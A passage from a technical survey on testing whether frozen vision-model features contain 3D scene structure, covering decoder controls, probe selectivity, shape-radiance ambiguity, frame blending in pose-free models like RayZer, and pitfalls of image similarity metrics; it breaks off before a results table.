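Unlike a deterministic decoder, a generative decoder can produce different images from the same features, so researchers can see what changes between them. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, used this to examine image models trained without labels. They froze each model and trained a diffusion model to generate images from the 2,048-number vectors it produced for photographs. They reasoned that whatever stays the same across images generated from one vector is encoded in that vector, while whatever varies is not.

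They first checked whether the generated images matched the vectors. When they passed the images back through DINO, the nearest real photograph in its feature space was almost always the original. Images generated from a network trained with labels matched less well, and the original's average rank among the nearest photographs was 5.65.

During training, these models have a small extra network, called a projector, on top of the main one, and users normally discard it afterwards. The method's samples from the main network's features kept an animal's pose and size, while those from the projector's features varied much more. Consistent with this, linear classifiers were 8 to 10 percentage points less accurate on the projector's features than on the main network's.

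As with the Generative Query Network, samples may also agree on a property because it is typical. Bordes and colleagues drew seven samples per model in this comparison. If a decoder with no information about a chair drew four legs 90 per cent of the time, all seven samples would show four legs 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷). With eight equally likely wall colours, all seven samples would match by chance about once in 262,000 cases. The method is therefore much more reliable for properties that vary widely.

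A better check is to change the property in the original photograph and see whether the samples change with it. Bordes and colleagues enlarged a photograph, shifted it and removed its colour. Samples from the main network's features reflected the changes in size and colour, even though its training had favoured features that stay the same under such changes. They didn't reflect a vertical shift. This test largely rules out the decoder prior as an explanation, because the prior stays the same when the photograph changes.

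Variation can also mislead, because a decoder may fail to use information in the features. The researchers gave their system street scenes in which flat colours mark roads, cars and buildings. These images are very unlike the photographs it was trained on, and the diffusion model reconstructed them poorly. The researchers then trained another diffusion model on such images, using the same frozen DINO features, and its reconstructions almost matched the originals, so most of the failure came from the first decoder. The second decoder had also learned what these street scenes usually look like, which probably explains some of the improvement, but it still needed the features to reproduce a particular street.

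None of these pictures came from a new camera position, so they provide little evidence about 3D structure. But the same procedure would work in a re-rendering test. Researchers could move one chair in the real room, encode the new photographs and check whether the chair moves correctly in samples from a third camera position.

### Taking the features away

The most direct way to measure a decoder's contribution is to run the test without the features. Researchers can train a decoder of the same design that receives only the camera pose. Its score shows how well a decoder can do by relying on what scenes typically look like, as with the 90 per cent for chair legs. Blanking the input of an existing model requires no new training, but the result is harder to interpret because the model was not trained on blank inputs.

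Blanking can still be useful for narrower questions. Wu and colleagues noticed grid-like patterns in the features of their view synthesis models. When they set all the colours in the context views to zero but kept the camera rays, the patterns remained, so they couldn't have come from the photographs.

Another control is to shuffle the features, so that the decoder receives one room's features but has to draw another room. Because the decoder still gets inputs of the usual kind, any drop in score comes from the loss of the match between features and room. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses shuffling to test whether language models encode geography, and turns the result into a single number:

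error reduction = 1 − (error in the real task / error in the shuffled task)

A value of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the probe did no better than with shuffled data. The paper shuffles the answers ten times and averages the results. The same formula works with the squared error of a picture and with other baselines. In Feat2GS on DTU, for example, RADIO's error is 73 per cent lower than the baseline's.

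Swapping a kitchen's features for another kitchen's is a stricter test than swapping them for a bedroom's, which will lower the score even if the features encode only the type of room. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to probes that sort a language model's internal states into successful and failed ones. Earlier states in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat this control.

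A third control keeps the network's design but gives it random weights. Probes of language models can still score high with random weights. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained linear probes to identify parts of speech from the features of ELMo, an early language model. The probes were right for 97.2 per cent of words with one trained layer, 96.6 per cent with another, and 96.3 per cent with an untrained network in place of those layers.

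A control with random weights shows how much the model's training contributed. It doesn't show what a decoder could achieve without the scene, because random weights can preserve most of the information in the input. A re-rendering test on an image model needs both this control and a decoder that receives no features, since beating the second only shows that the features carry some information about the scene.

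### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang also proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For each real task they built a control task, in which every word has a random label that stays the same wherever it appears. "Cat" might always count as a verb and "run" always as an adjective. Since the labels follow no grammatical rule, a probe can only learn them by memorising the label of each word. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

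| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe was only slightly better than the linear one at the real task but much better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy on the real task, so most of its capacity had been unnecessary there. Dropout, a common way to discourage memorising, didn't reliably help.

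To test how much the decoder contributes, researchers could repaint the held-out views so that each type of object has an arbitrary colour, with all lamps green and all sofas purple. If a decoder learned to draw these views as well as the real ones, they would have good reason to suspect that it was memorising facts about types of object instead of reading the appearance of particular objects from the features.

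A weakness of such a control is that the decoder still needs features that distinguish lamps from sofas. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection to control tasks in general. Its method reads a language model's knowledge by giving it a learned prompt, and it reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on random labels. Judged by selectivity, it would be the least trustworthy probe in the paper, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. Control tasks assume that only the probe can learn random labels, which seems to be false when a method uses the model's own abilities. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, low selectivity leaves it unclear whether a probe has relied on irrelevant features. Low selectivity is a reason for caution, but it does not prove that the property is missing.

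### Should the decoder be small?

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea that small probes are better. If the aim is to measure how much information the features contain, every probe gives a lower limit:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − L

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before looking at the features, and L is the probe's average loss on new data, measured in bits. A better probe has a lower loss and gives a tighter bound. A small probe may miss information that the features contain. On this view, a probe learning the task is no different from the features encoding the answer, because no probe can extract information that the features lack.

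Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, reply that the distinction is real. They split the loss into three parts:

L = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best those features allow. A low loss can therefore reflect rich features or a probe that has learned the task well.

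For a single set of features, Pimentel and colleagues have the better argument. The divergence can't be negative, so a low loss always requires informative features. The reply matters more when researchers compare encoders. Suppose a property has 3 bits of uncertainty. Encoder A contains 2.5 bits about it, but the decoder falls short of the best possible predictions by 0.5 bits, so the loss is 1.0. Encoder B contains less information, 2.3 bits, but it is easier to use, so the decoder falls short by only 0.1 bits and the loss is lower, at 0.8.

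Both sides recommend controls, but of different kinds. Pimentel and colleagues remove information from the features and measure how much worse the probe performs. In one of their experiments, BERT's features contained at most 12 per cent more information about grammatical relations than features that identified each word but ignored its context. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that randomising the features is equivalent in theory to randomising the labels, and say that the two methods agree closely in practice. Their evidence for close agreement is weaker than they suggest, because the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.09 to 0.16 across more than 10,000 probe settings. This is about the same as the correlation between accuracy and loss within a single method.

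The right decoder size depends on the claim being tested. To test whether a scene's layout can be recovered from the features at all, researchers can use a large decoder and compare it with an equally large one that doesn't receive the features. A small decoder is better for testing whether the layout is easy to extract. To answer both questions, they can train decoders of several sizes on the model's frozen features and on those of an untrained copy of the network. If the trained features give much better reconstructions with a small decoder but the difference disappears with a large one, training has mainly made the layout easier to extract.

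## Can a model render the right views without the right geometry?

Comparing a decoder's pictures with and without the features shows whether the pictures depend on the features, but not whether the underlying geometry is right. A model can put a surface at the wrong distance and compensate by letting the surface's colour change with the viewing angle. It can also blend nearby photographs without estimating where the camera is. In both cases, the pictures can look right close to the context views and wrong further away.

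### A wall in the wrong place

When a camera moves sideways by b metres, a point at distance Z shifts in the image by

shift = f × b / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 500 and two cameras 0.1 metres apart, a point two metres away shifts by 25 pixels and a point three metres away by 16.7.

Suppose two photographs taken from different positions show a patterned wall two metres away, but a model places the wall three metres away. If every point on the wall has one fixed colour, the model can match only one of the photographs, because its pattern will be 8.3 pixels out of place in the other.

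If a point's colour may depend on the viewing direction, the model can match both photographs perfectly. The line from the first camera to a point on the false wall crosses the real wall at one spot, and the line from the second camera crosses it 3.3 centimetres further along. Seen from each camera, every point on the false wall only has to have the colour of the spot where that camera's line crosses the real wall.

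This stops working when the camera moves further. At 0.3 metres from the first position, the pattern should shift by 75 pixels, but neither photograph determines which colours the false wall should show from there. If the model reuses the colours it showed the second camera, the pattern shifts by only 58.3 pixels. The error is much smaller halfway between the two original cameras. Mixing both sets of colours there draws each edge twice, about four pixels to either side of the correct position.

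*NeRF++* (Zhang, Riegler and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem the *shape-radiance ambiguity* and shows that it applies to any object. Radiance is the light that leaves a surface in each direction. A sphere can replace the object and still fit every photograph. The ray through each pixel of each photograph meets the sphere at some point, and the sphere only needs to have that pixel's colour at that point when seen along that ray.

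They trained a NeRF to represent a toy bulldozer as a sphere in this way, using 50 synthetic images from viewpoints spread over a hemisphere. The model reproduced the training images very well but failed on new views. *Addressing the Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in View-Dependent Radiance Fields* (2022) states more generally that if colours can vary finely enough with direction, almost any shape can fit the camera images.

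A close fit to the training photographs is therefore no evidence that the shape is right. Held-out views are better evidence, but only if they are far enough from the training cameras. Zhang, Riegler and colleagues note that the sphere could produce good new views if the photographs were extremely dense. Light field rendering, an older technique, similarly interpolates between closely spaced photographs. With cameras that dense, every held-out view could look right even if the shape were entirely wrong.

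### Why NeRF usually finds reasonable shapes

In practice, NeRF rarely learns a sphere in place of a bulldozer. Zhang, Riegler and colleagues suggest that wrong shapes need colours that change quickly with viewing direction, which NeRF's network is bad at representing. In the wall example, the two cameras view a point on the false wall from directions less than two degrees apart, yet the point may have to look black from one and white from the other. A point on a matt wall in the right place would look the same from every direction.

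NeRF's network receives the viewing direction only near its last layers, so it has few weights for producing colours that depend on direction. It also encodes direction with sine waves of frequencies up to 2⁴, compared with 2¹⁰ for position. To test the explanation, the researchers built a version that treats direction and position alike. Averaged over three DTU scenes, PSNR fell from 35.4 to 31.4 decibels for views between the training cameras and from 30.3 to 25.9 for views beyond them.

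This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers scored only the pictures, not the shapes. If wrong shapes were the main cause, the drop should probably have been much larger beyond the training cameras than between them, but it was about four decibels in both cases.

*VDN-NeRF* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured shape accuracy using NeuS, a relative of NeRF that represents a scene by each point's distance to the nearest surface. The researchers varied the number of layers that compute direction-dependent colour. The shape of a metallic ball was most accurate with eight layers, while that of a boat with few reflections was most accurate with one. Adding layers beyond these numbers made both shapes less accurate. Too few layers also caused errors, because the model distorted the shape to account for reflections.

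No single limit on direction-dependent colour works for every scene. The limit also helps less with shiny surfaces, or with a lamp that moves with the camera, because the true colours then change quickly with direction too. *Reducing Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in Radiance Fields with a Closed-Form Color Estimation Method* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes other methods that add penalties on the density itself, for example to make it smoother or sparser. These penalties are assumptions about typical scenes, so in a re-rendering test they can improve the shape without any information from the features.

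Sparse context views make the test stricter, because a wrong shape then has to look right across larger changes of viewpoint. This is consistent with Feat2GS, which used at most seven context views and found that image and shape scores agreed closely. Giving each point the same colour from every direction would make the test stricter still. The false wall could then no longer match both photographs, although reflections would raise every model's error.

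### Blending frames

Blending nearby context views, or *interpolation*, is a particular risk for models that infer the camera poses themselves.

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, RayZer, without pose labels. For the DL3DV dataset, RayZer receives 24 frames of a video and predicts a camera pose for each. It computes the scene representation from 16 frames, renders the other eight from their predicted poses, and learns from the difference between the rendered and real frames. With evenly spaced frames, it reached 24.36 decibels, compared with 23.69 for LVSM, which received poses from standard software.

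RayZer predicts the pose of a held-out frame from that frame itself. It describes each pose with nine numbers, which are too few to pass on the whole picture but enough to encode something like "40 per cent of the way from frame 7 to frame 8". A decoder that receives this can mix the two frames and get a low error. The training objective does not favour the true camera pose over such a mixing instruction.

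RayZer also labels each frame with its place in the video, which makes mixing easier. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the frames during training, PSNR fell from 24.36 to 20.56 decibels. They attribute the drop to losing a useful cue, that neighbouring frames have similar poses. In *E-RayZer*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), several of whom also developed RayZer, are more critical. They conclude that RayZer combines some real 3D understanding with video interpolation, and identify the frame labels as a main cause.

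E-RayZer replaces RayZer's learned decoder with Gaussian splatting, which forces the predicted poses to work as real camera poses. *IRIS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise between these two designs. Its model picks 3D points along each new camera ray, projects them into the context views to collect features, and uses a transformer to combine the features into a colour. The paper compares the three models on ordered frames from DL3DV and counts a predicted pose as accurate if the rotation between two cameras and the direction of movement are both within 15 degrees of the truth.

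| Model | How it renders | PSNR (dB) | Accurate poses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayZer | learned decoder, scene tokens | 26.3 | 1.0 |
| IRIS | features at projected 3D points, learned mixing | 25.4 | 86.9 |
| E-RayZer | Gaussian splatting | 21.2 | 82.4 |

RayZer rendered the best images but had by far the least accurate poses. When Li and colleagues shuffled the frames, IRIS and E-RayZer did about as well as before, but RayZer failed. Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast after retraining RayZer with their own improved architecture. The retrained RayZer beat E-RayZer on image quality by about one decibel on DL3DV, but only 0.6 per cent of its poses were accurate, compared with 88.4 per cent for E-RayZer.

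These figures alone don't prove that RayZer ignores the camera's position. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that its predicted poses don't match real ones. But a model that consistently used a stretched or bent coordinate system could render correctly even though its poses looked wrong to an outside observer, so they score RayZer with its own predicted poses.

They also report two results in RayZer's favour. A small network trained on its frozen pose features recovered the camera's rotation to within 10 degrees in 47.6 per cent of cases on DL3DV, compared with 39.3 per cent for a pose estimator trained from scratch with labels. On synthetic objects, they rendered new views by interpolating between the predicted poses of two neighbouring frames, which gave 27.01 decibels, compared with 19.56 for copying the nearest rendered view.

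The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. If RayZer's poses encoded only a position between frames, a pose halfway between those of two neighbouring frames would still produce a good picture of the view halfway between them. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to use the poses where the same frames aren't available.

### Moving a camera path to another scene

This is why Mitchel and colleagues require transferability. Take two videos, A and B, of different scenes but with the same camera movement. The model infers the poses g_A from A and computes the scene representation z_B from the context views of B. The poses are transferable if

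h(z_B; g_A) ≈ I_B

where h is the decoder and I_B stands for the real frames of B. "40 per cent of the way from frame 7 to frame 8" fails this test, because those two frames were probably taken from different positions in B.

A model that receives true camera poses meets the criterion automatically, provided it can render its own scenes. The same movement has the same poses in both videos, so swapping them changes nothing. The test is therefore informative only about models that infer poses, such as RayZer and RUST, not about LVSM or LagerNVS. It also doesn't check the scene's geometry, so a model with perfectly transferable poses could still place the wall at three metres.

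Pairs of real videos with identical camera movement are rare, so there is usually no real frame to compare a rendered frame with. Mitchel and colleagues compare the camera movement instead, using a score they call *True Pose Similarity*. They render scene B with the poses from A, use VGGT to estimate the camera path in the rendered frames, and compare it with VGGT's estimate for the real frames of A. The main score, AUC at 20°, runs from 0 to 100 and combines accuracy in rotation and direction of movement, for errors of up to 20 degrees.

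A model could match the camera path perfectly by drawing scene A instead of scene B, so the researchers say the score needs a separate check of the pictures. They report FID, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. But frames copied from A would still look like typical frames from the dataset, so FID would probably miss the copying, and looking at the pictures is a safer check.

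The choice of pose estimator also matters. COLMAP, the standard software, could process only 9.4 per cent of RayZer's transferred videos on RealEstate10K and 52.1 per cent of those from XFactor, the researchers' own model. VGGT processed every video in a separate robustness test, but it isn't perfectly consistent. When the researchers compared RealEstate10K videos with slightly distorted copies, the average score with VGGT was 80.8, so a score in the 40s is closer to the practical maximum than it seems.

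### How RayZer, RUST and XFactor did

Mitchel and colleagues tested the three models on 4,000 random pairs of videos from each of four datasets. XFactor's AUC at 20° was more than five times that of RayZer or RUST. The researchers conclude that both other models fail completely, even though some of their pictures look reasonable. RUST did slightly better than RayZer. It estimates the pose from only part of the held-out frame but has to draw the whole frame, so it has less opportunity to pass on information about the picture.

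The code for RayZer and RUST was not public at the time, so the researchers rebuilt both models. RayZer's developers confirmed that the RayZer copy was faithful. The RUST copy differs more from its original because the copy lacks a separate scene representation, so its failure is stronger evidence about RUST's training method than about the original system.

Another group later found a similar gap for RayZer, using the same protocol on DL3DV (Prestel, Baumann and colleagues, 2026, *RayDer*). The direction of movement was within 20 degrees of the target in 32 per cent of cases for RayZer and 83 per cent for XFactor. RayZer did better on rotation, with 48 per cent of cases within 10 degrees, but XFactor reached 93 per cent.

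XFactor avoids blending by starting with only two frames. Its pose encoder receives both, but its decoder receives only one and must render the other, so it has no second context view to blend with the first.

The pose could still contain information about the picture, so Mitchel and colleagues also made transfer part of the training. They divide each frame into quarters and make two versions of the same pair of frames, each with a different half of the quarters hidden. They also vary the colours and sharpness. The two versions share the same camera movement but show different pixels. XFactor infers the pose from one version and must use it to render the other. The researchers wait until after this training to fine-tune the model to use several context views.

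They then changed one part of the two-frame design at a time. Both columns give the AUC at 20° on RealEstate10K. The transfer column measures whether poses work in another scene, and the probe column measures how well a probe recovers the real camera pose from the pose encoder's frozen output.

| Version | Transfer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| XFactor, two frames | 47.2 | 54.8 |
| Pose limited to 16 numbers, no transfer training | 40.6 | 47.2 |
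| No transfer training | 36.8 | 49.8 |
| Explicit rotation and translation, no transfer training | 35.7 | 50.6 |
| Decoder sees one more view | 33.1 | 48.0 |
| Encoder and decoder see one more view | 7.2 | 47.4 |

Showing both the pose encoder and the decoder one more view cut the transfer score from 47.2 to 7.2, while the probe score fell only from 54.8 to 47.4. On DL3DV, the transfer score similarly fell from 44.8 to 6.3 and the probe score from 61.2 to 58.1. The inferred pose still contained much information about the real camera, but applying it to another scene no longer moved the camera the same way. Almost all of this failure would have gone unnoticed with the probe score alone.

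The model with the extra view also had transfer training, but that evidently wasn't enough. This may be because both masked versions come from the same frames. An instruction to mix frames 1 and 2 works equally well in either version, so the training doesn't penalise it. The damage seems to come from letting both parts of the model see several views, since adding a view to the decoder alone did much less harm.

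Surprisingly, the model transferred slightly worse when its poses had to be a rotation and a translation than when they could be any 256 numbers. A pose in the correct mathematical format can still encode a mixing instruction.

RayDer reaches almost the same transfer scores as XFactor without any transfer training. Prestel and colleagues observed that, with many context views, inferred poses mainly encode time within the video, so they train the model to predict a second view from one, a third from two, and so on, in random order. In a smaller version of the model, this raised the share of transferred rotations within 10 degrees from 70.9 to 86.0 per cent. XFactor and RayDer differ in most other respects, but the important similarity is probably that both have to predict a view from a single context view during training.

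In a re-rendering test with known poses, the pose can't contain a mixing instruction, but the decoder may still blend context views from either side of the new camera. Transferability can't detect this blending. Placing cameras outside the range of the context views is a better test, though even an accurate model performs worse there. Mitchel and colleagues show that LVSM, which receives true poses, also renders blurred or warped images from such cameras.

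### Reading the viewing direction from frozen features

The false wall and the blended frames both go unnoticed when the test cameras are close to the training cameras. Ding shows that the same weakness affects probes of frozen vision models and proposes a way to correct it.

In ordinary photographs, a probe could infer the viewing direction from where the objects appear in the image. Ding prevented this in images of pairs of spheres by adjusting every camera's focal length and orientation to keep the spheres' centres at the same pixels. The spheres' apparent sizes, the shading, the shadows and the appearance of the chequered floor still change with the viewing direction.

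For each of the eight models, Ding averaged the features in a small square at the centre of each sphere and fitted a linear readout to predict the cosine and sine of the viewing angle. As a control, Ding gave decoders only two-dimensional cues measured from the image, such as the spheres' apparent sizes and the positions and shapes of their shadows. If these cues predict the viewing angle as well as a model's features do, the readout's success isn't evidence that the model represents anything three-dimensional.

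Ding fitted all the readouts on cameras that moved along six circles and tested them on new scenes with cameras on four ellipses. A test view counts as within *coverage* if the nearest training camera is less than a quarter of the distance between the spheres away, and outside coverage if it is at least half that distance away. The table gives the average error in degrees. Random guessing would give 90.

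| Input to the readout | Within coverage | Outside coverage |
|---|---|---|
| MAE features | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| PixArt-α features | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| DINOv2 features | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| SigLIP features | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 features | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| CLIP features | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| DiT-XL/2 features | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 features | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| Image measurements, small neural network | 2.4 | 63.4 |
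| Image measurements, linear | 9.3 | 101.6 |

Within coverage, a small control network given a few image measurements did as well as the best vision models. A conventional probing study would have stopped there and could not have told the two apart. Outside coverage, the control's error rose to 63.4 degrees, while seven of the eight vision models stayed below 9. The features of those seven evidently contain the direction in a form that carries over to new camera positions, and the control's image measurements don't explain this.

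The models may have seen similar viewpoints during pretraining. Only the readout is new to these cameras, so the test measures how the features are organised, not whether a model can handle an unfamiliar view. It also covers only viewing direction, which a model can encode while still being wrong about distances.

Re-rendering tests could use the same split, grouping the scores for held-out views by distance from the nearest context camera. The distant views should show surfaces that also appear in the context views, so that a low score reflects wrong geometry rather than missing information. In the wall example, a camera 0.3 metres from the first position would be suitable, because most of the wall is still visible and the error has grown to 16.7 pixels.

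### Where the readouts stop working

The good results outside coverage depend on the objects. Ding repeated the test with other shapes and with scanned household objects. These are the errors outside coverage, in degrees:

| Objects | PixArt-α | DINOv2 | Image measurements, small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 6.5 | 6.8 | 63.4 |
| Cubes, turned differently in each scene | 9.8 | 31.7 | 79.1 |
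| Cubes, faces aligned with the pair | 34.3 | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Cylinders | 67.8 | 54.6 | 86.5 |
| Scanned objects | 94.4 | 47.5 | 42.2 |

For cylinders, both models' readouts were accurate within about three degrees inside coverage, so a test limited to nearby cameras would not have revealed a problem. Ding suggests that the readouts relied on surface cues, such as how much of a cylinder's top is visible. These cues correlate with viewing direction among the training cameras, but they also depend on the camera's height.

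Scanned objects are closest to real photographs, and results on them vary most between models. Outside coverage, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an error of 14.4 degrees and MAE had an error of 21.8 degrees, both much better than the image measurements. PixArt-α did slightly worse than random guessing. With only eight test scenes, small differences between models mean little, but these are large. Ding also found that the features of each pair of scanned objects encode direction differently, so a readout fitted to other pairs applies less well to a new one.

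One confound affects all these comparisons. Every camera outside coverage was also at a height that no training camera had near the same viewing direction, so the failures with cylinders and aligned cubes could come from the new height rather than the distance to the training cameras. Separating the two would require training cameras at several heights for each direction.

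## What does a poor rendering show?

A poor rendering is weak evidence that a model's features lack 3D structure. The test succeeds only if the features contain the geometry, the decoder extracts it, the camera is in the right place, and the scoring method gives a nearly correct picture a high score. A failure in any of these can produce the same low score. Similarly, under Pimentel and colleagues' inequality, a decoder's loss gives a lower bound on the information in the features but no upper bound.

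### Decoders that miss what the features contain

WorldMirror 2.0, a network that estimates depth, camera poses and Gaussian blobs from a few photographs, has accurate geometry but renders badly. In *RDGSplat* (Zheng, Xiang and Zhang, 2026), it scored 71.6 out of 100 for camera poses on RealEstate10K, compared with 47.4 for VGGT, and its depth estimates for street scenes were about as accurate as VGGT's. But its renderings from two RealEstate10K context views scored only 20.9 decibels, the lowest in the comparison.

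The researchers then froze the whole network, copied its depth and blob decoders, and trained the copies only to draw held-out views. The score rose to 23.5 decibels, a reduction of about 45 per cent in squared error from the same features. The new decoders also slightly corrected the estimated camera positions, which may account for some of the gain. The original decoders had learned to put surfaces where they really are. According to Zheng and colleagues, that training doesn't determine how thick a layer of blobs should be, or where the blobs must sit to be visible from a new position. The original pictures therefore had empty borders and blurred surfaces.

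When the copied decoders started from random weights, the pictures were worse than the original ones. Someone who tried only that version might have concluded that the features lacked the necessary information. Feat2GS needs its warm start for a similar reason. Zheng and colleagues reached 25.1 decibels by also adding trainable blocks inside the network, but those blocks change the features, so this figure does not measure the original features.

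Reading features from the wrong layer can also make a model look worse than it is. When El Banani and colleagues matched points between similar views of a room, one block of Stable Diffusion gave 66 per cent correct matches and an earlier block only 10 per cent.

### Cameras in the wrong place

A single photograph doesn't determine the size of a scene. Suppose a model gets the shape of a room exactly right but makes it 20 per cent too large. With a focal length of 500 pixels and a camera that moves 0.2 metres sideways, a chair two metres away should shift by 50 pixels. The model puts the chair at 2.4 metres, so in the rendering it shifts by only 41.7 pixels. Every object in the rendering is out of place, but moving the model's camera by 0.24 metres instead would correct them all.

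Researchers often handle this by adjusting the test camera to fit the real photograph, as Feat2GS does. Tseng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Misaligned Benchmarks for Single-View Novel View Synthesis*, found that this search often settles on a wrong position if it starts too far from the right one. They instead match points between the rendering and the photograph, calculate the camera pose from the 3D positions of those points, and then refine it. They also score only the parts of the scene that the input photograph shows.

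Flash3D, a model that predicts blobs from one photograph, scored 14.52 decibels on RealEstate10K with the usual alignment and 22.04 with the new procedure, so its squared error was more than five times smaller. The higher score agrees with what Flash3D's developers had found by aligning its output with a reconstruction of the entire scene. Earlier papers had reported that models working purely with images beat those using explicit blobs, but Tseng and colleagues found the opposite with the new procedure.

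Alignment makes the test somewhat easier, but a scene with badly distorted geometry should still score poorly. If the distances to a chair and a wall are wrong by different factors, no single camera pose can correct both.

### Colour and detail that the features don't keep

Many vision models learn to ignore colour, which is why raw pixel colours beat all ten models in Feat2GS's Texture mode. A picture with perfect geometry scores only 14 decibels if every pixel is 0.2 too dark.

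Feature grids can also be too coarse for a sharp picture. *Learning from Unlabelled Videos Using Contrastive Predictive Neural 3D Mapping* (Harley, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) represented street scenes with feature volumes whose cells were 25 centimetres wide and held 32 numbers each. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a cell five metres away covers about 25 pixels in each direction. Such a grid can record where a car is without recording its number plate. Halving the cell width would require eight times as many cells, and the researchers' graphics cards were already short of memory.

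### When plain grey scores higher

PSNR compares pixels at the same position, so it can penalise a small displacement more than missing detail. Suppose the target image is a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. If a decoder draws the stripes perfectly but one pixel too far to the side, every black pixel falls where a white one should be, and vice versa. The squared error is 1 everywhere, and the PSNR is 0 decibels. A plain grey rectangle has a squared error of 0.25 everywhere and scores 6 decibels. SSIM also scores the grey rectangle higher, at about 0 compared with almost −1 for the displaced stripes.

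Shifting stripes n pixels wide by one pixel makes one pixel in n wrong, so the mean squared error is 1/n. The two pictures have equal error when the stripes are four pixels wide, and the shifted stripes have the lower error only when they are wider than that.

A small depth error can cause this. In the earlier example of a wall two metres away and two cameras 0.1 metres apart, the pattern should shift by 25 pixels. If the model places the wall at 2.08 metres, the shift is 24 pixels. A model that misjudges the distance by 4 per cent can therefore score lower than one that contains no information about the stripes.

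Real photographs have less extreme patterns, but the effect is still large. According to *Sharp Monocular View Synthesis in Less Than a Second* (2025), shifting an image by 1 per cent lowered its PSNR to 11.2 decibels and its SSIM to 0.375, compared with 10.7 and 0.351 for a mean image used as a baseline. In *View Synthesis with Sculpted Neural Points* (2022), shifting the images from NeRF and from the paper's own method by one pixel made them score lower than those from a visibly worse method on both PSNR and SSIM. The paper's own method still scored better on LPIPS.

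Newer perceptual scores tolerate displacement better. DreamSim combines several deep networks and adjusts them to human judgments of similarity. In *MS-GS* (2025), its score hardly changed when images moved by a few pixels, but fell steadily as the researchers added blur. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) also found that DreamSim separated minor defects from serious damage better than PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS.

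But a score that doesn't penalize a displacement also doesn't penalize the depth error that caused it. DreamSim is therefore suitable for testing whether features contain a scene's general layout, but not for checking distances. To check those, researchers could match points between the rendering and the photograph, as Tseng and colleagues do, and report how far apart the matched points are after alignment.

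### Useful 3D features behind blurry pictures

Harley and colleagues provided an early example of a model whose pictures were much worse than its features. They built on Tung and colleagues' feature-volume model, which learns by predicting the colours of a held-out view, and asked whether another training target would produce features more useful for detecting objects.

They trained on CARLA, a driving simulator, with views from a hemisphere of camera positions in front of a car. The model received colour images with depth measurements from up to five positions, and had to predict what another position would show. One version predicted colours. The other predicted features, which it compared with features computed directly from the held-out view. If d is the distance between two feature vectors and α is a fixed margin, its loss was

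max(d − α, 0) for a matching pair, and max(α − d, 0) for a non-matching pair

The first part of the loss pulls together features of the same place, and the second pushes apart features of different places. The researchers applied this loss to both the rendered feature maps and the cells of the 3D grid.

They then trained a detector to draw 3D boxes around cars in KITTI, a set of real street scenes. The scores below, from 0 to 100, combine how many cars the detector found with how many of its detections were correct. The column headings show how much a predicted box had to overlap the true one to count as correct (their shared volume divided by their combined volume).

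| Training before detection | Feature layers | 33% overlap | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | trained with the detector | 59 | 52 | 17 |
| Predicting colours | frozen | 64 | 54 | 15 |
| Matching features | frozen | 67 | 58 | 15 |
| Predicting colours | trained further | 65 | 55 | 18 |
| Matching features | trained further | 70 | 60 | 19 |

Training to match features helped more than training to predict colours, but the frozen versions of the two tied at the strictest threshold, where both did slightly worse than a detector trained from scratch. Their features seem to have been more useful for finding cars than for placing the boxes precisely. In CARLA, the researchers varied the number of labelled examples from 100 to 80,000, and both kinds of earlier training helped most when labels were few.

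A second test gives better evidence about poor renderings. Harley and colleagues took a patch from a rendered view and looked for the same patch among 1,000 candidates from real views. The colour-trained model rendered the streets blurrily and almost never ranked the right patch first. But when the researchers searched for matching cubes in its 3D grid, the right one came first 42 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance. Its pictures alone would have suggested that it had learned very little. The model trained to match features in both 2D and 3D ranked the right patch first 20 per cent of the time and the right cube first 80 per cent of the time.

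Some of the 42 per cent may come from the depth measurements in the input, which already put surfaces in the right cells. Testing a grid from an untrained network would have shown how much. Still, Kaashyap and colleagues later found in SNAP that colours were also a worse training target than features.

### Reading geometry without drawing it

A direct probe avoids many of these problems because it predicts a geometric quantity instead of a picture. El Banani and colleagues used three tests on frozen features. For two of them, they trained small convolutional networks, one to predict the depth at each pixel and another to predict the direction the surface faces. The third was the matching test described earlier, which needs no trained probe. They kept the 1,000 most distinctive matches for each pair of photographs and checked them against the true geometry.

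These are the results for photographs of household objects. The depth column gives the percentage of pixels within 25 per cent of the true value, and the orientation column gives the percentage within 11.25 degrees. The last two columns give the percentage of correct matches for viewpoint changes of up to 30 degrees and of 90 to 120 degrees, using the block with the best average from each model.

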